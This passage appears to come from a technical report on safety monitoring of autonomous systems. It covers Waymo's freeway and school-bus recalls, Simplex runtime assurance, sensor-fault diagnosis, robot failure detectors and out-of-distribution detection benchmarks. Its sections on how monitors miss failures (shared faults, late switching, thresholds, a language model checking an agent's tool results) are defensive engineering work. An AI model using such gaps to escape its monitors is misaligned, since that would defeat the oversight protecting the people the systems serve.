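In both San Francisco cases the cars stopped, but not always for long enough or in the right place. On freeways in 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop before entering places they should have stayed out of.

Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way on 18 May. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who wrote that the car had "swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops".

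According to the filing, the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, Waymo says only that the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that did not recognise the zone had a detection problem, while one that recognised it but drove in to avoid something else had a problem with its response. The filing does not show which explanation applies to which car, what the other hazards were, or whether any of the seven cars requested help.

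Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents and then recalled 3,871 vehicles. The software update, which it began installing on 16 June, covered both possible failures by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight against other hazards. It also makes cars slow down when they detect that they *may* be in such a zone, which is a form of graceful degradation. Waymo added ways to identify planned closures in advance and gave its remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered one.

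Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Barmann reported on 30 July that those in the Bay Area would follow within days. Waymo counted eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November it updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars entered lanes marked as closed with cones. They were on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

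About a day later, a Waymo car came up behind a police "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. A video shows what the car did, but not whether its software had identified the patrol car as police or treated it as a slow vehicle to get past.

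On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers both carrying passengers and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, although the order applied only in California. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). This was Waymo's second halt of the year on California's freeways, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

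Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be its whole driverless fleet. Rivers reported that at the end of the month Waymo still had no final remedy and was instead keeping its cars off freeways. The DMV will keep its restriction until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action.

The ban on freeway driving works because it does not depend on the cars detecting anything. It narrows the operational design domain to roads where Waymo trusts them more. The software remedies were weaker in this respect, since even a car that slows down as a precaution must first detect some sign of a closure. In the accounts of these incidents, company reviewers, police and regulators identified the problem, and no account describes a car that recognised its own mistake and withdrew.

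Waymo said that the entries happened in unusual circumstances and that nobody had reported a collision or an injury, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company described the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology as it moves into more complex driving.

### Stops that were too weak or too short

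Waymo's recall over flooded roads concerned how its cars responded to a hazard they had detected. On faster roads, the cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As on the freeways, Waymo's interim measure was to keep its cars away from the hazard. It tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall.

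A car can also stop correctly and then leave too soon. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. Waymo had already updated the software when it filed the report in December 2025. Claims Journal reported that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

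The second recall of 19 November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had been following an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. The published description does not make clear whether the car dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer or misread what it saw next. If it dropped the instruction, the failure resembles Cruise's, where the software stopped tracking a person who was still there.

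### Counts without rates

It is hard to tell from these cases how common bad stops are. For the blackout, Waymo published how many dark signals its cars got through, but not how many cars stopped at one and stayed there. For the freeways, there were 13 entries in April and May and 11 in October and November, but there are no figures for miles driven or for closures the cars handled correctly. Entries continued after the June update, and without those figures nobody outside the company can tell whether the update made them rarer.

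Calculating a proper rate for fallback stops would require knowing how many times cars began a fallback and, for each one, where the car stopped, how long it stayed there and whether a person had to step in. Waymo's account of the blackout and its construction-zone filing include none of this information.

Waymo does cite its crash record. By the time of its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company had driven more than 200 million miles (about 320 million kilometres) without a human driver, and Rivers notes that it puts its rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers. If that comparison is sound, it matters a great deal in deciding whether the cars should be on the road, but it doesn't show whether they stop when and where they should. None of the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes involved a collision, and a car can block a junction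 during a blackout without hitting anything.

Even a crash report can leave out the failed stop. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA about the San Francisco collision, from 3 and 11 October 2023, did not mention that the car had moved again and dragged the pedestrian.

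## How can a separate monitor catch what the main system misses?

The wheel-slip check that finally stopped the Cruise car worked because it did not depend on the collision software. Engineers apply the same idea when software they cannot fully verify runs an aircraft, a car or a robot. In this approach, called *runtime assurance*, they add a simpler component that watches the main system and takes over before that system causes harm.

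### A trusted backup and a switch

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which goes back to the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It has two controllers and a *decision module* that switches between them. The *advanced controller*, which may be a neural network, does the job well but is too complex to prove safe. The *baseline controller* is simple enough to verify but can do little more than keep the system out of danger, for instance by braking.

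The advanced controller proposes a command many times a second, and the decision module predicts where each command would take the system. The module lets the command through if the baseline controller could still keep the system safe from there. Otherwise, it uses the baseline controller's command. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to learned controllers, stresses that the baseline controller only has to keep the system safe, not match the advanced controller's abilities.

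The advanced controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to predict that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, not detect that the pilot was unconscious, and the same manoeuvre would have worked for a distracted pilot or a faulty autopilot.

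The design must specify when the baseline controller gives control back. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the system can switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out motors and unsettles passengers. Auto GCAS therefore keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Other designs wait for a person to restart the system.

Aviation has a standard for this approach, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to proving at the design stage that a complex function is safe. With runtime assurance, the proof has to cover the much simpler monitor, switch and backup instead. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group that includes engineers from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, explained the reasoning behind the 2021 revision while it was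 under way.

### The last moment to switch

A backup is useful only if it takes over while it can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it meets every safety constraint and operating limit. The *recoverable set* is a subset of the admissible states within which the baseline controller can keep the system indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

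This car's state is recoverable as long as its stopping distance, *v*²/(2*a*), is no more than its distance from the wall. At a speed *v* of 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a deceleration *a* of 5 m/s², the car must be at least 40 metres from the wall.

But a decision module that waits until the car is 40 metres from the wall will switch too late. Suppose it checks every half second, and the advanced controller can accelerate at 3 m/s². If the car passes a check at exactly 40 metres and then accelerates, it is 10.4 metres closer at the next check and travelling at 21.5 m/s. It now needs 46.2 metres to stop and has 29.6, so it hits the wall at about 46 km/h even with full braking. To prevent this, the module has to switch when the car is still 56.6 metres away (10.4 plus 46.2). If it checks every twentieth of a second, it can wait until the car is just under 42 metres away.

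Designers usually handle this by shrinking the recoverable set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long each step lasts. A wide margin causes more unnecessary interventions. In a 1995 study, the developers of Auto GCAS tested what pilots would tolerate by having them dive towards the ground from various angles and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The developers concluded that a recovery would not bother pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

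Few systems have a recoverable set that can be written in one line. For a complex vehicle, engineers may be able to work out only a small part of the set in advance, so the monitor switches to the backup early and often. The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends safely. Auto GCAS works this way, comparing its projected recovery path with a stored map of the terrain. The simulation has to end in a state that the system can maintain, such as standstill for a car. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its equivalent may be a circle it can fly safely for a long time.

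### A safety rule with a numerical margin

The decision module needs its safety constraints in a form that software can check. *Temporal logic* is a notation for rules about what must hold over time. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of two aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other. For a one-minute flight, the rule is

G₍₀,₆₀₎ (*d*(*t*) ≥ 30),

where *d*(*t*) is the separation in metres at time *t*, and G ("globally") means that the condition holds at every moment from 0 to 60 seconds. The rule also has a numerical margin, the smallest value of *d*(*t*) − 30 during the flight. If the separation falls from 48 metres to 33 and then grows again, the margin is +3 metres. If it falls to 27, the margin is −3 and the aircraft have broken the rule.

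A margin is more useful than a plain pass or fail because a monitor can respond in steps, perhaps with a warning when the margin falls below 20 metres and a forced turn when it falls below 10. But the margin measures only how close the aircraft are to breaking the rule, not whether they can still avoid it. At a separation of 33 metres and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the margin is still 3 metres, but the aircraft will break the rule in 0.15 seconds. A monitor therefore has to apply the rule to the aircraft's predicted paths as well as their current positions.

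### When sensors disagree

All of these calculations depend on an accurate estimate of the system's position. If a sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by 20 metres, the decision module will switch 20 metres too late. A false reading can even make the backup dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failed navigation unit could cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore runs its own integrity checks and does not intervene if a part it depends on has failed.

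*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a way to trace disagreements between a driverless car's sensors to the faulty part. The software runs tests that each cover a known set of possible faults. For example, one test might check whether the lidar and camera detect the same obstacles. The software then looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain which tests passed and which failed.

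Suppose a car also has a radar, and the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, while those two agree. A single faulty camera would explain all three results. The software therefore treats the camera as faulty, since the alternative requires the lidar and radar to both be wrong in the same way. Antonante and colleagues also derive how many simultaneous faults a given set of tests can identify with certainty, which depends on the system's redundancy.

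Real tests sometimes miss faults or raise false alarms, so a second version of the method uses probabilities. In the simplest model, each fault independently has some chance of making a test fail. If a faulty lidar and a faulty camera would each make the comparison fail nine times in ten, then under this model the test should miss only one case in 100 when both are faulty. But if both sensors have missed the same pedestrian, their lists match and the comparison passes. The model is therefore least accurate when both sensors make the same mistake, which is the most important case to catch.

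Checking for consistency over time can catch some of these cases. A pedestrian should not vanish from the middle of the scene, and a car's estimated position should not jump by several metres between two readings. Adding such checks slightly improved fault identification. Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. The monitors typically ran in under five milliseconds and, in realistic scenarios, detected failures early enough for the car to stop before an accident. The researchers left the choice of response to future work.

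A monitor can also check a robot's camera images against the robot's movements. *ActFovea* (2026) describes one that uses a robot arm's joint positions and recent commands to predict how the image should change. If the arm moves and the image stays the same, the camera feed is probably frozen. When the researchers replayed old images to the robot, the monitor detected the impairment and brought the robot to a safe, controlled stop in every trial. It also corrected milder disturbances, raising the robot's success rate by 9.8 percentage points when images arrived late.

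### Failure detectors for learned robots

Robots increasingly learn tasks such as folding a towel from demonstrations, often with a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It is hard to write a formula for doing such tasks properly, so researchers have built monitors that learn what a failing attempt looks like. These monitors detect failures whatever the cause, including ordinary mistakes as well as impairments.

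Many of these detectors set their alarm threshold by *conformal prediction*. Researchers record the detector's scores during successful attempts, then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of those attempts, say 5%, would ever cross it. The threshold can change over the course of the task. The false alarm rate stays near 5% as long as later successes resemble the recorded ones.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful attempts, so it treats anything sufficiently unfamiliar as a failure. They tested it on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Its balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the detector catches and the share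 of successes it does not flag. These figures use whichever scoring method did best in each test, which a user could not know in advance.

In one simulated test, the researchers shifted the camera by 10 cm partway through a task, a real impairment, and thresholds set under normal conditions still worked well. On the physical robot, however, most of the scoring methods flagged far too many attempts when the towel was crumpled or a new colour, and some flagged nearly every success. Xu and colleagues note that the successes in these conditions were often slow and jerky. They no longer resembled the recorded successes, so the guarantee on false alarms did not hold.

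*SAFE* (2025) introduced a detector that reads the activations of the vision-language-action model itself. The detector learned from successes and failures on several tasks and was then tested on tasks it had not seen. Across four simulated settings, it gave a random failed attempt a higher score than a random successful one an average of 81–82% of the time on familiar tasks and 77–78% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. It adds less than a millisecond to each step because the model has already computed the activations.

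In October 2026, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues showed in *Progress Probes $P^2$* that an even simpler detector can compete with it. It uses the activations to estimate how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the usual schedule. They tested it on 600 simulated attempts against two versions of SAFE and against Robometer, a much larger model that estimates progress from video. The table gives the share of failures each detector had caught by different points in the attempt, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms.

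| Detector | After a quarter | Halfway | After three quarters | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, without memory of earlier steps | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, as released | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer, trained further on these tasks | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Every detector caught fewer than 40% of failures by the halfway point and missed at least 23% altogether. Some late alarms are unavoidable because an attempt that goes wrong near the end shows no earlier sign. Still, a robot relying on one of these detectors would often finish a failed attempt without an alarm.

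Results on a physical robot arm varied widely between tasks. The Progress Probe scored 0.92 at telling healthy moments from failed ones when the arm moved an open bag of candy, but 0.26 when it poured coffee beans. Guessing would score 0.5. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans barely change the image, so the activations barely change either. Oddly, the probe scored 0.84 on pouring when it was trained only on other tasks. Neither pouring score is very reliable, because each task had only 20 attempts. The version of SAFE with memory scored 0.85 in simulation but 0.58 on the real arm.

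Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at when warnings come. Their detector, *ReAP*, judges the current image and predicts the result of the robot's next planned movements, so in principle it can raise an alarm before anything has gone wrong. They compared it with eight other detectors on ten simulated household tasks, using another AI model to estimate when each failure began. With the robot model π₀, ReAP's alarms came before the failure by an average of 4.5% of the attempt, or about 24 steps out of 535. SAFE's alarms came 2–6% of the attempt after it.

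Two older detectors gave even earlier warnings, but only because they raised alarms almost all the time. One of them, Diff-DAgger, caught 99% of failures, but its balanced accuracy of only 53% implies that it also flagged about 93% of successes. ReAP caught 78% of failures and, by the same calculation, flagged about 5% of successes. With a different robot model, OpenVLA, it caught 81% of failures but flagged about 27% of successes. On tasks it had not seen in training, ReAP's balanced accuracy fell to 68%, only slightly higher than that of the other detectors.

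On real robots, ReAP's balanced accuracy ranged from 71% for folding cloth to 90% for stacking plates. Liu and colleagues only recorded its alarms and let the robot carry on, so that they could compare all the detectors on the same attempts. The results therefore don't show whether stopping at the alarm would have prevented the failure, or whether the robot could have stopped safely with a plate in its gripper.

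The share of alarms that are false also grows as robots improve, because failures become rarer. If a robot fails 10% of the time, a detector that catches 64% of failures and flags 5% of successes will raise 64 true alarms and 45 false ones in 1,000 attempts. If the robot fails only 1% of the time, the same detector will raise about 6 true alarms and 50 false ones.

### The arithmetic of shared faults

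Adding a second check can reduce misses. If two checks each miss one impairment in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one impairment in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

Suppose a tenth of each check's misses have a common cause that defeats both checks at once, such as fog that obscures every camera, and the rest are independent. The common cause makes both checks miss in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of cases. The independent misses coincide in another 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of cases. Both checks therefore miss together in 0.001081 of cases, or about one in 900, which is almost 11 times the rate if all misses were independent.

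| Number of checks | Share of misses with a common cause | How often all of them miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 2 | 10% | About 1 in 900 |
| 3 | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |

A third check barely helps if the same cause defeats it too. Cutting the shared misses from 10% to 1% helps far more, even with only two checks. The 10% is an assumption, and the detector studies above do not measure how often two monitors miss the same failure. ReAP provides some indirect evidence, since its two parts share their visual features and the layer that produces the score. In the OpenVLA tests, combining them raised balanced accuracy only from 76.4%, for the better part alone, to 77.0%. Overlapping misses could explain the small gain, but so could extra false alarms, because an alarm from either part counts.

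A shared computer, like shared training data or weather, can cause the monitor and the main system to fail together. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the baseline controller and the decision module run correctly in every cycle. If they run on the same computer as the advanced controller, a fault in the operating system can disable all three.

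### The case against relying on monitors

Critics can object that a monitor checks only what somebody thought to specify. Waymo's vehicles entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in autumn without a collision, so a monitor that guarded only against collisions could have allowed all 11 entries. Even a narrow rule needs many exceptions. Auto GCAS must not act during landing or mid-air refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. Rules can also conflict, for example if avoiding the ground would take a drone into a no-fly zone.

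The usual reply is to combine narrow rules with something broader. Antonante and colleagues include an "unknown failure mode" in their list of faults, and detectors trained only on successes don't need a list. Broader detection can catch failures nobody foresaw, but it can also raise false alarms, as with Xu's towels, because much of what is unfamiliar is harmless. Hobbs and colleagues defend the narrow approach. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told them that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

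Shared training data is a harder problem for learned monitors. Antonante and colleagues note that two image classifiers trained on similar data may both assign the same wrong label. The same could happen when a second language model checks an agent's tool results. Designers can make the checks as different as possible, for instance by comparing camera images with joint sensor readings, as ActFovea does, or with a physical limit on a car's speed. Such checks are unlikely to be wrong in the same way as a neural network, but they detect fewer kinds of error. For example, a joint sensor can reveal a frozen image but not a mislabelled object.

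The last objection is that Simplex assumes somebody has proved the baseline controller safe. That is feasible for a car facing a wall but much harder for one in the middle lane of a motorway, where braking may cause a crash from behind. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching is limited by how well designers can describe the states from which the baseline controller can recover. The system takes control from the advanced controller too late if they overestimate this set, and unnecessarily if they underestimate it.

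*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that works without the missing proof. The backup can be an unverified neural network because the system checks the backup's plans as it runs. The system always keeps one complete plan that has passed this check and ends in a safe state. At each step, the backup proposes a new plan, which the system adopts only if it passes the same check. Otherwise, the system follows the stored plan. In simulated groups of F-16s, the neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands but caused no collisions.

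The proof now depends on the check, which relies on a model of how the aircraft moves and on accurate information about where it is. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee no longer holds if the real system departs too far from its model. Designers can allow for a range of possible movements instead of a single predicted path, but the wider the range, the earlier the backup has to take over. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against using runtime assurance as a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

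## Can a neural network tell that its inputs are unlike its training data?

A runtime monitor's guarantee depends on a model of how the system behaves. A neural network has no such model, only its training examples, and no one can guarantee how it will behave on inputs that differ from them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to catch these inputs by scoring how unfamiliar each input is.

### Why a classifier can be confident about nonsense

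An image classifier computes one number, called a *logit*, for each class it knows. The softmax function turns the logits *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, so it has to divide its confidence among the classes it knows, even if the image belongs to none of them. Training doesn't correct this, because it rewards only features that tell the known classes apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog.

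In one common type of network, confidence can grow with distance from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. If someone multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays within one region, where every logit changes linearly with the multiplier. Suppose the two logits of a two-class network grow there as 3*a* and 2*a*, where *a* is the multiplier. The gap between them is *a*, so the confidence is 99.3% at *a* = 5 and 99.995% at *a* = 10.

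The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. It is more of a concern for a faulty sensor that reports an absurdly large distance or speed. Designers can also change the network, for example by adding an extra class whose probability overtakes the others far from the training data, as in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023).

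### Scores from the outputs

The oldest standard score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the largest of the *p*ᵢ. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed treating an input as suspect when this probability is low. The classifier already computes it, so the check requires almost no extra computation.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the *energy* instead:

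*E* = −log Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Two sets of logits show how the scores differ.

| Logits | Highest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 99.95% | −10.0005 |
| (4, −4, −5) | 99.95% | −4.0005 |

Each logit in the second row is 6 lower than the one above it. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities are identical and no threshold on them can separate the two inputs. The energy also depends on how high the logits are, so a threshold of −7 would accept the first input and flag the second. Liu and colleagues found a similar pair among real images. A familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

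Energy and softmax also treat ambiguous inputs differently. A photograph of a cat beside a dog might produce logits of (10, 10, 1). The highest softmax probability is then only 50%, which suggests an unfamiliar input, but the energy is −10.7, which suggests a familiar one. In the 2020 experiments, energy did better on average, but softmax was slightly more reliable at separating familiar images from pictures of textures.

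### Scores from the features

Other scores use the activations just before the logits, a list of numbers *h* called the input's *features*. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far these features are from the nearest class average, taking into account how much familiar features normally vary in each direction:

*D*² = minᵢ (*h* − *μ*ᵢ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*ᵢ)

Here *μ*ᵢ is the average for class *i*, and *C* is the covariance matrix, which records the normal variation. Suppose familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A point 2 units from the average has a distance of 1 in the first direction, which is ordinary, and 4 in the second, which is rare. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the score and combined distances from several layers of the network. *A Systematic Analysis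 of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a newer version, Mahalanobis++, which first scales every list of features to the same length so that length cannot affect the score.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the Mahalanobis distance's assumption that each class forms a single oval cloud. Its score is the distance from the input to the *k*-th closest training example, after all features are scaled to length 1. Using the tenth neighbour instead of the first, for example, keeps one odd training image from making everything near it seem similar to the training data. The detector has to store and search the training features, which takes more memory and time than storing a few averages.

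### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually report two figures. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher suspicion score than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 50%. If three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5, the detector ranks five of the six pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 83%.

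AUROC covers all thresholds at once, but a working system has to use one. The *false-positive rate at 95% detection*, or FPR95, is measured at a single threshold. In image benchmarks, a "positive" is a familiar input, so the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector also accepts and so fails to flag. In driving benchmarks, a positive is a pixel that belongs to an unfamiliar object, so the threshold is set to catch 95% of those pixels, and FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that raise a false alarm.

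FPR95 is measured at the threshold where a detector accepts 95% of familiar images, so even a detector with a perfect score on an image benchmark gives false alarms on the other 5%. At ten familiar images a second, that would be one false alarm every two seconds on average.

### Image benchmarks: near and far

Researchers call a shift *far* when the new images look very different from the training images and *near* when they show similar things from classes the network never learned. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on networks that had learned the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. The table gives the best results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of these networks. The near and far labels for the first five test sets follow *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), and the last test set was designed to be near.

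| Test images | Shift | Unfamiliar images missed (FPR95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| NINCO | Near | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The last set consists of 655 photographs that people had wrongly placed in ImageNet classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. The best detector missed almost two-thirds of the photographs. AUROC can understate this difficulty. On another set, IN1k-OOD, the best AUROC was slightly lower than on this set, at 83.3%, but the best detector missed only 48.2% of the images.

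These figures overstate the detectors' performance in one respect, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each test set after seeing the results. They also understate it, because some of the older sets contain images that do belong to ImageNet classes, and a detector that correctly accepts one of these is marked wrong.

Vision-language models, which compare an image with written class names, are also worse at detecting near shifts than far ones. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) missed 60.9% of images in NINCO, a near-shift dataset, but only 18.2% in Textures, a far-shift one. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that adding a measure of closeness to class averages greatly improved detection of far shifts but consistently worsened it on SSB-hard, another near-shift dataset.

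However, far shifts are not always easier to detect than near ones. In *AOE* (2026), the softmax score missed 48% of near images and 32% of far ones for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it missed 55% of near images and 59% of far ones.

Most of these benchmarks test for *semantic shift*, meaning new kinds of object. An impaired camera usually causes *covariate shift* instead, in which familiar objects look different because of blur, noise or glare. Good results on plants are therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice a dirty lens. *One Model, Many Behaviors* also includes synthetic images that test for weaknesses such as sensor failures, which are closer to an impairment.

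### Driving benchmarks

Driving benchmarks require a score for every pixel so that the car can locate unfamiliar objects. They do not group these objects by how closely they resemble the training data, but some test what happens when the roads change. Their main measure is *average precision*, which is high when most flagged pixels belong to unfamiliar objects, whatever the threshold for flagging.

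The obstacle test in the older SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark is nearly solved. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026), a road-scene detector unrelated to the robot monitor SAFE, reached an average precision of 95.5% and gave false alarms on 0.04% of normal pixels while catching 95% of obstacle pixels.

Results on ISSU, a newer benchmark with its own training images, are weaker. For unfamiliar objects in still images, *SAFe*'s average precision was 59% after training on ISSU's own scenes and 32% after training on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes. For obstacles on the road, it fell only from 96% to 94%. Changing the training data affected an earlier method, RbA, much more. When set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, RbA also wrongly flagged 1.7% of normal pixels after training on ISSU and 69% after training on Cityscapes.

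Results also depend heavily on which pixels are counted. Standard driving tests ignore everything outside the road and pavement. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) scored the same detector on whole images from LostAndFound, a test with small obstacles on the road. Its average precision fell from 87.46% to 0.20% because buildings, sky and plants set off so many false alarms. A car could check only the road surface, but it would then need another part of its software to find the road, and the same fog might impair that part too.

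A detector must also be fast enough. *SAFe* takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres. De Martino and colleagues' smaller detector processed 75 reduced-size images a second on a computer meant for vehicles. At that image size, its average precision was 40% on railway scenes with artificial obstacles, and when set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, it also flagged 37% of normal ones.

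### Choosing a threshold

Many of the robot failure detectors set their thresholds with conformal prediction. This method sorts the *n* scores recorded in normal operation from lowest to highest and takes the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the threshold, where *α* is the allowed false alarm rate.

Suppose a designer has 999 normal scores and allows 1% false alarms, which puts the threshold at the 990th-lowest score. If the next normal input comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 possible positions, and only the top ten are above the threshold. The probability of a false alarm is therefore 1%, averaged over the possible sets of recorded scores. The argument works for any score, even a poor one, because it uses only the order of the scores. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets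 a threshold in almost the same way for nearest-neighbour distances. A conformal threshold limits only false alarms, so a useless score would still miss about 99% of impairments.

A limit on the false-alarm rate per image may also be too weak for a long task. At ten images a second, a ten-minute journey produces 6,000 images and, at a 1% rate, about 60 false alarms. The designer can instead record the highest score from each of many normal journeys and use the same method to set a threshold from those scores. With 99 journeys and an allowed rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth highest of the 99 scores. A new journey under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. But this threshold is much higher than the per-image one, so the detector is likely to miss an impairment that makes every image only slightly unusual.

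### Adding up weak evidence

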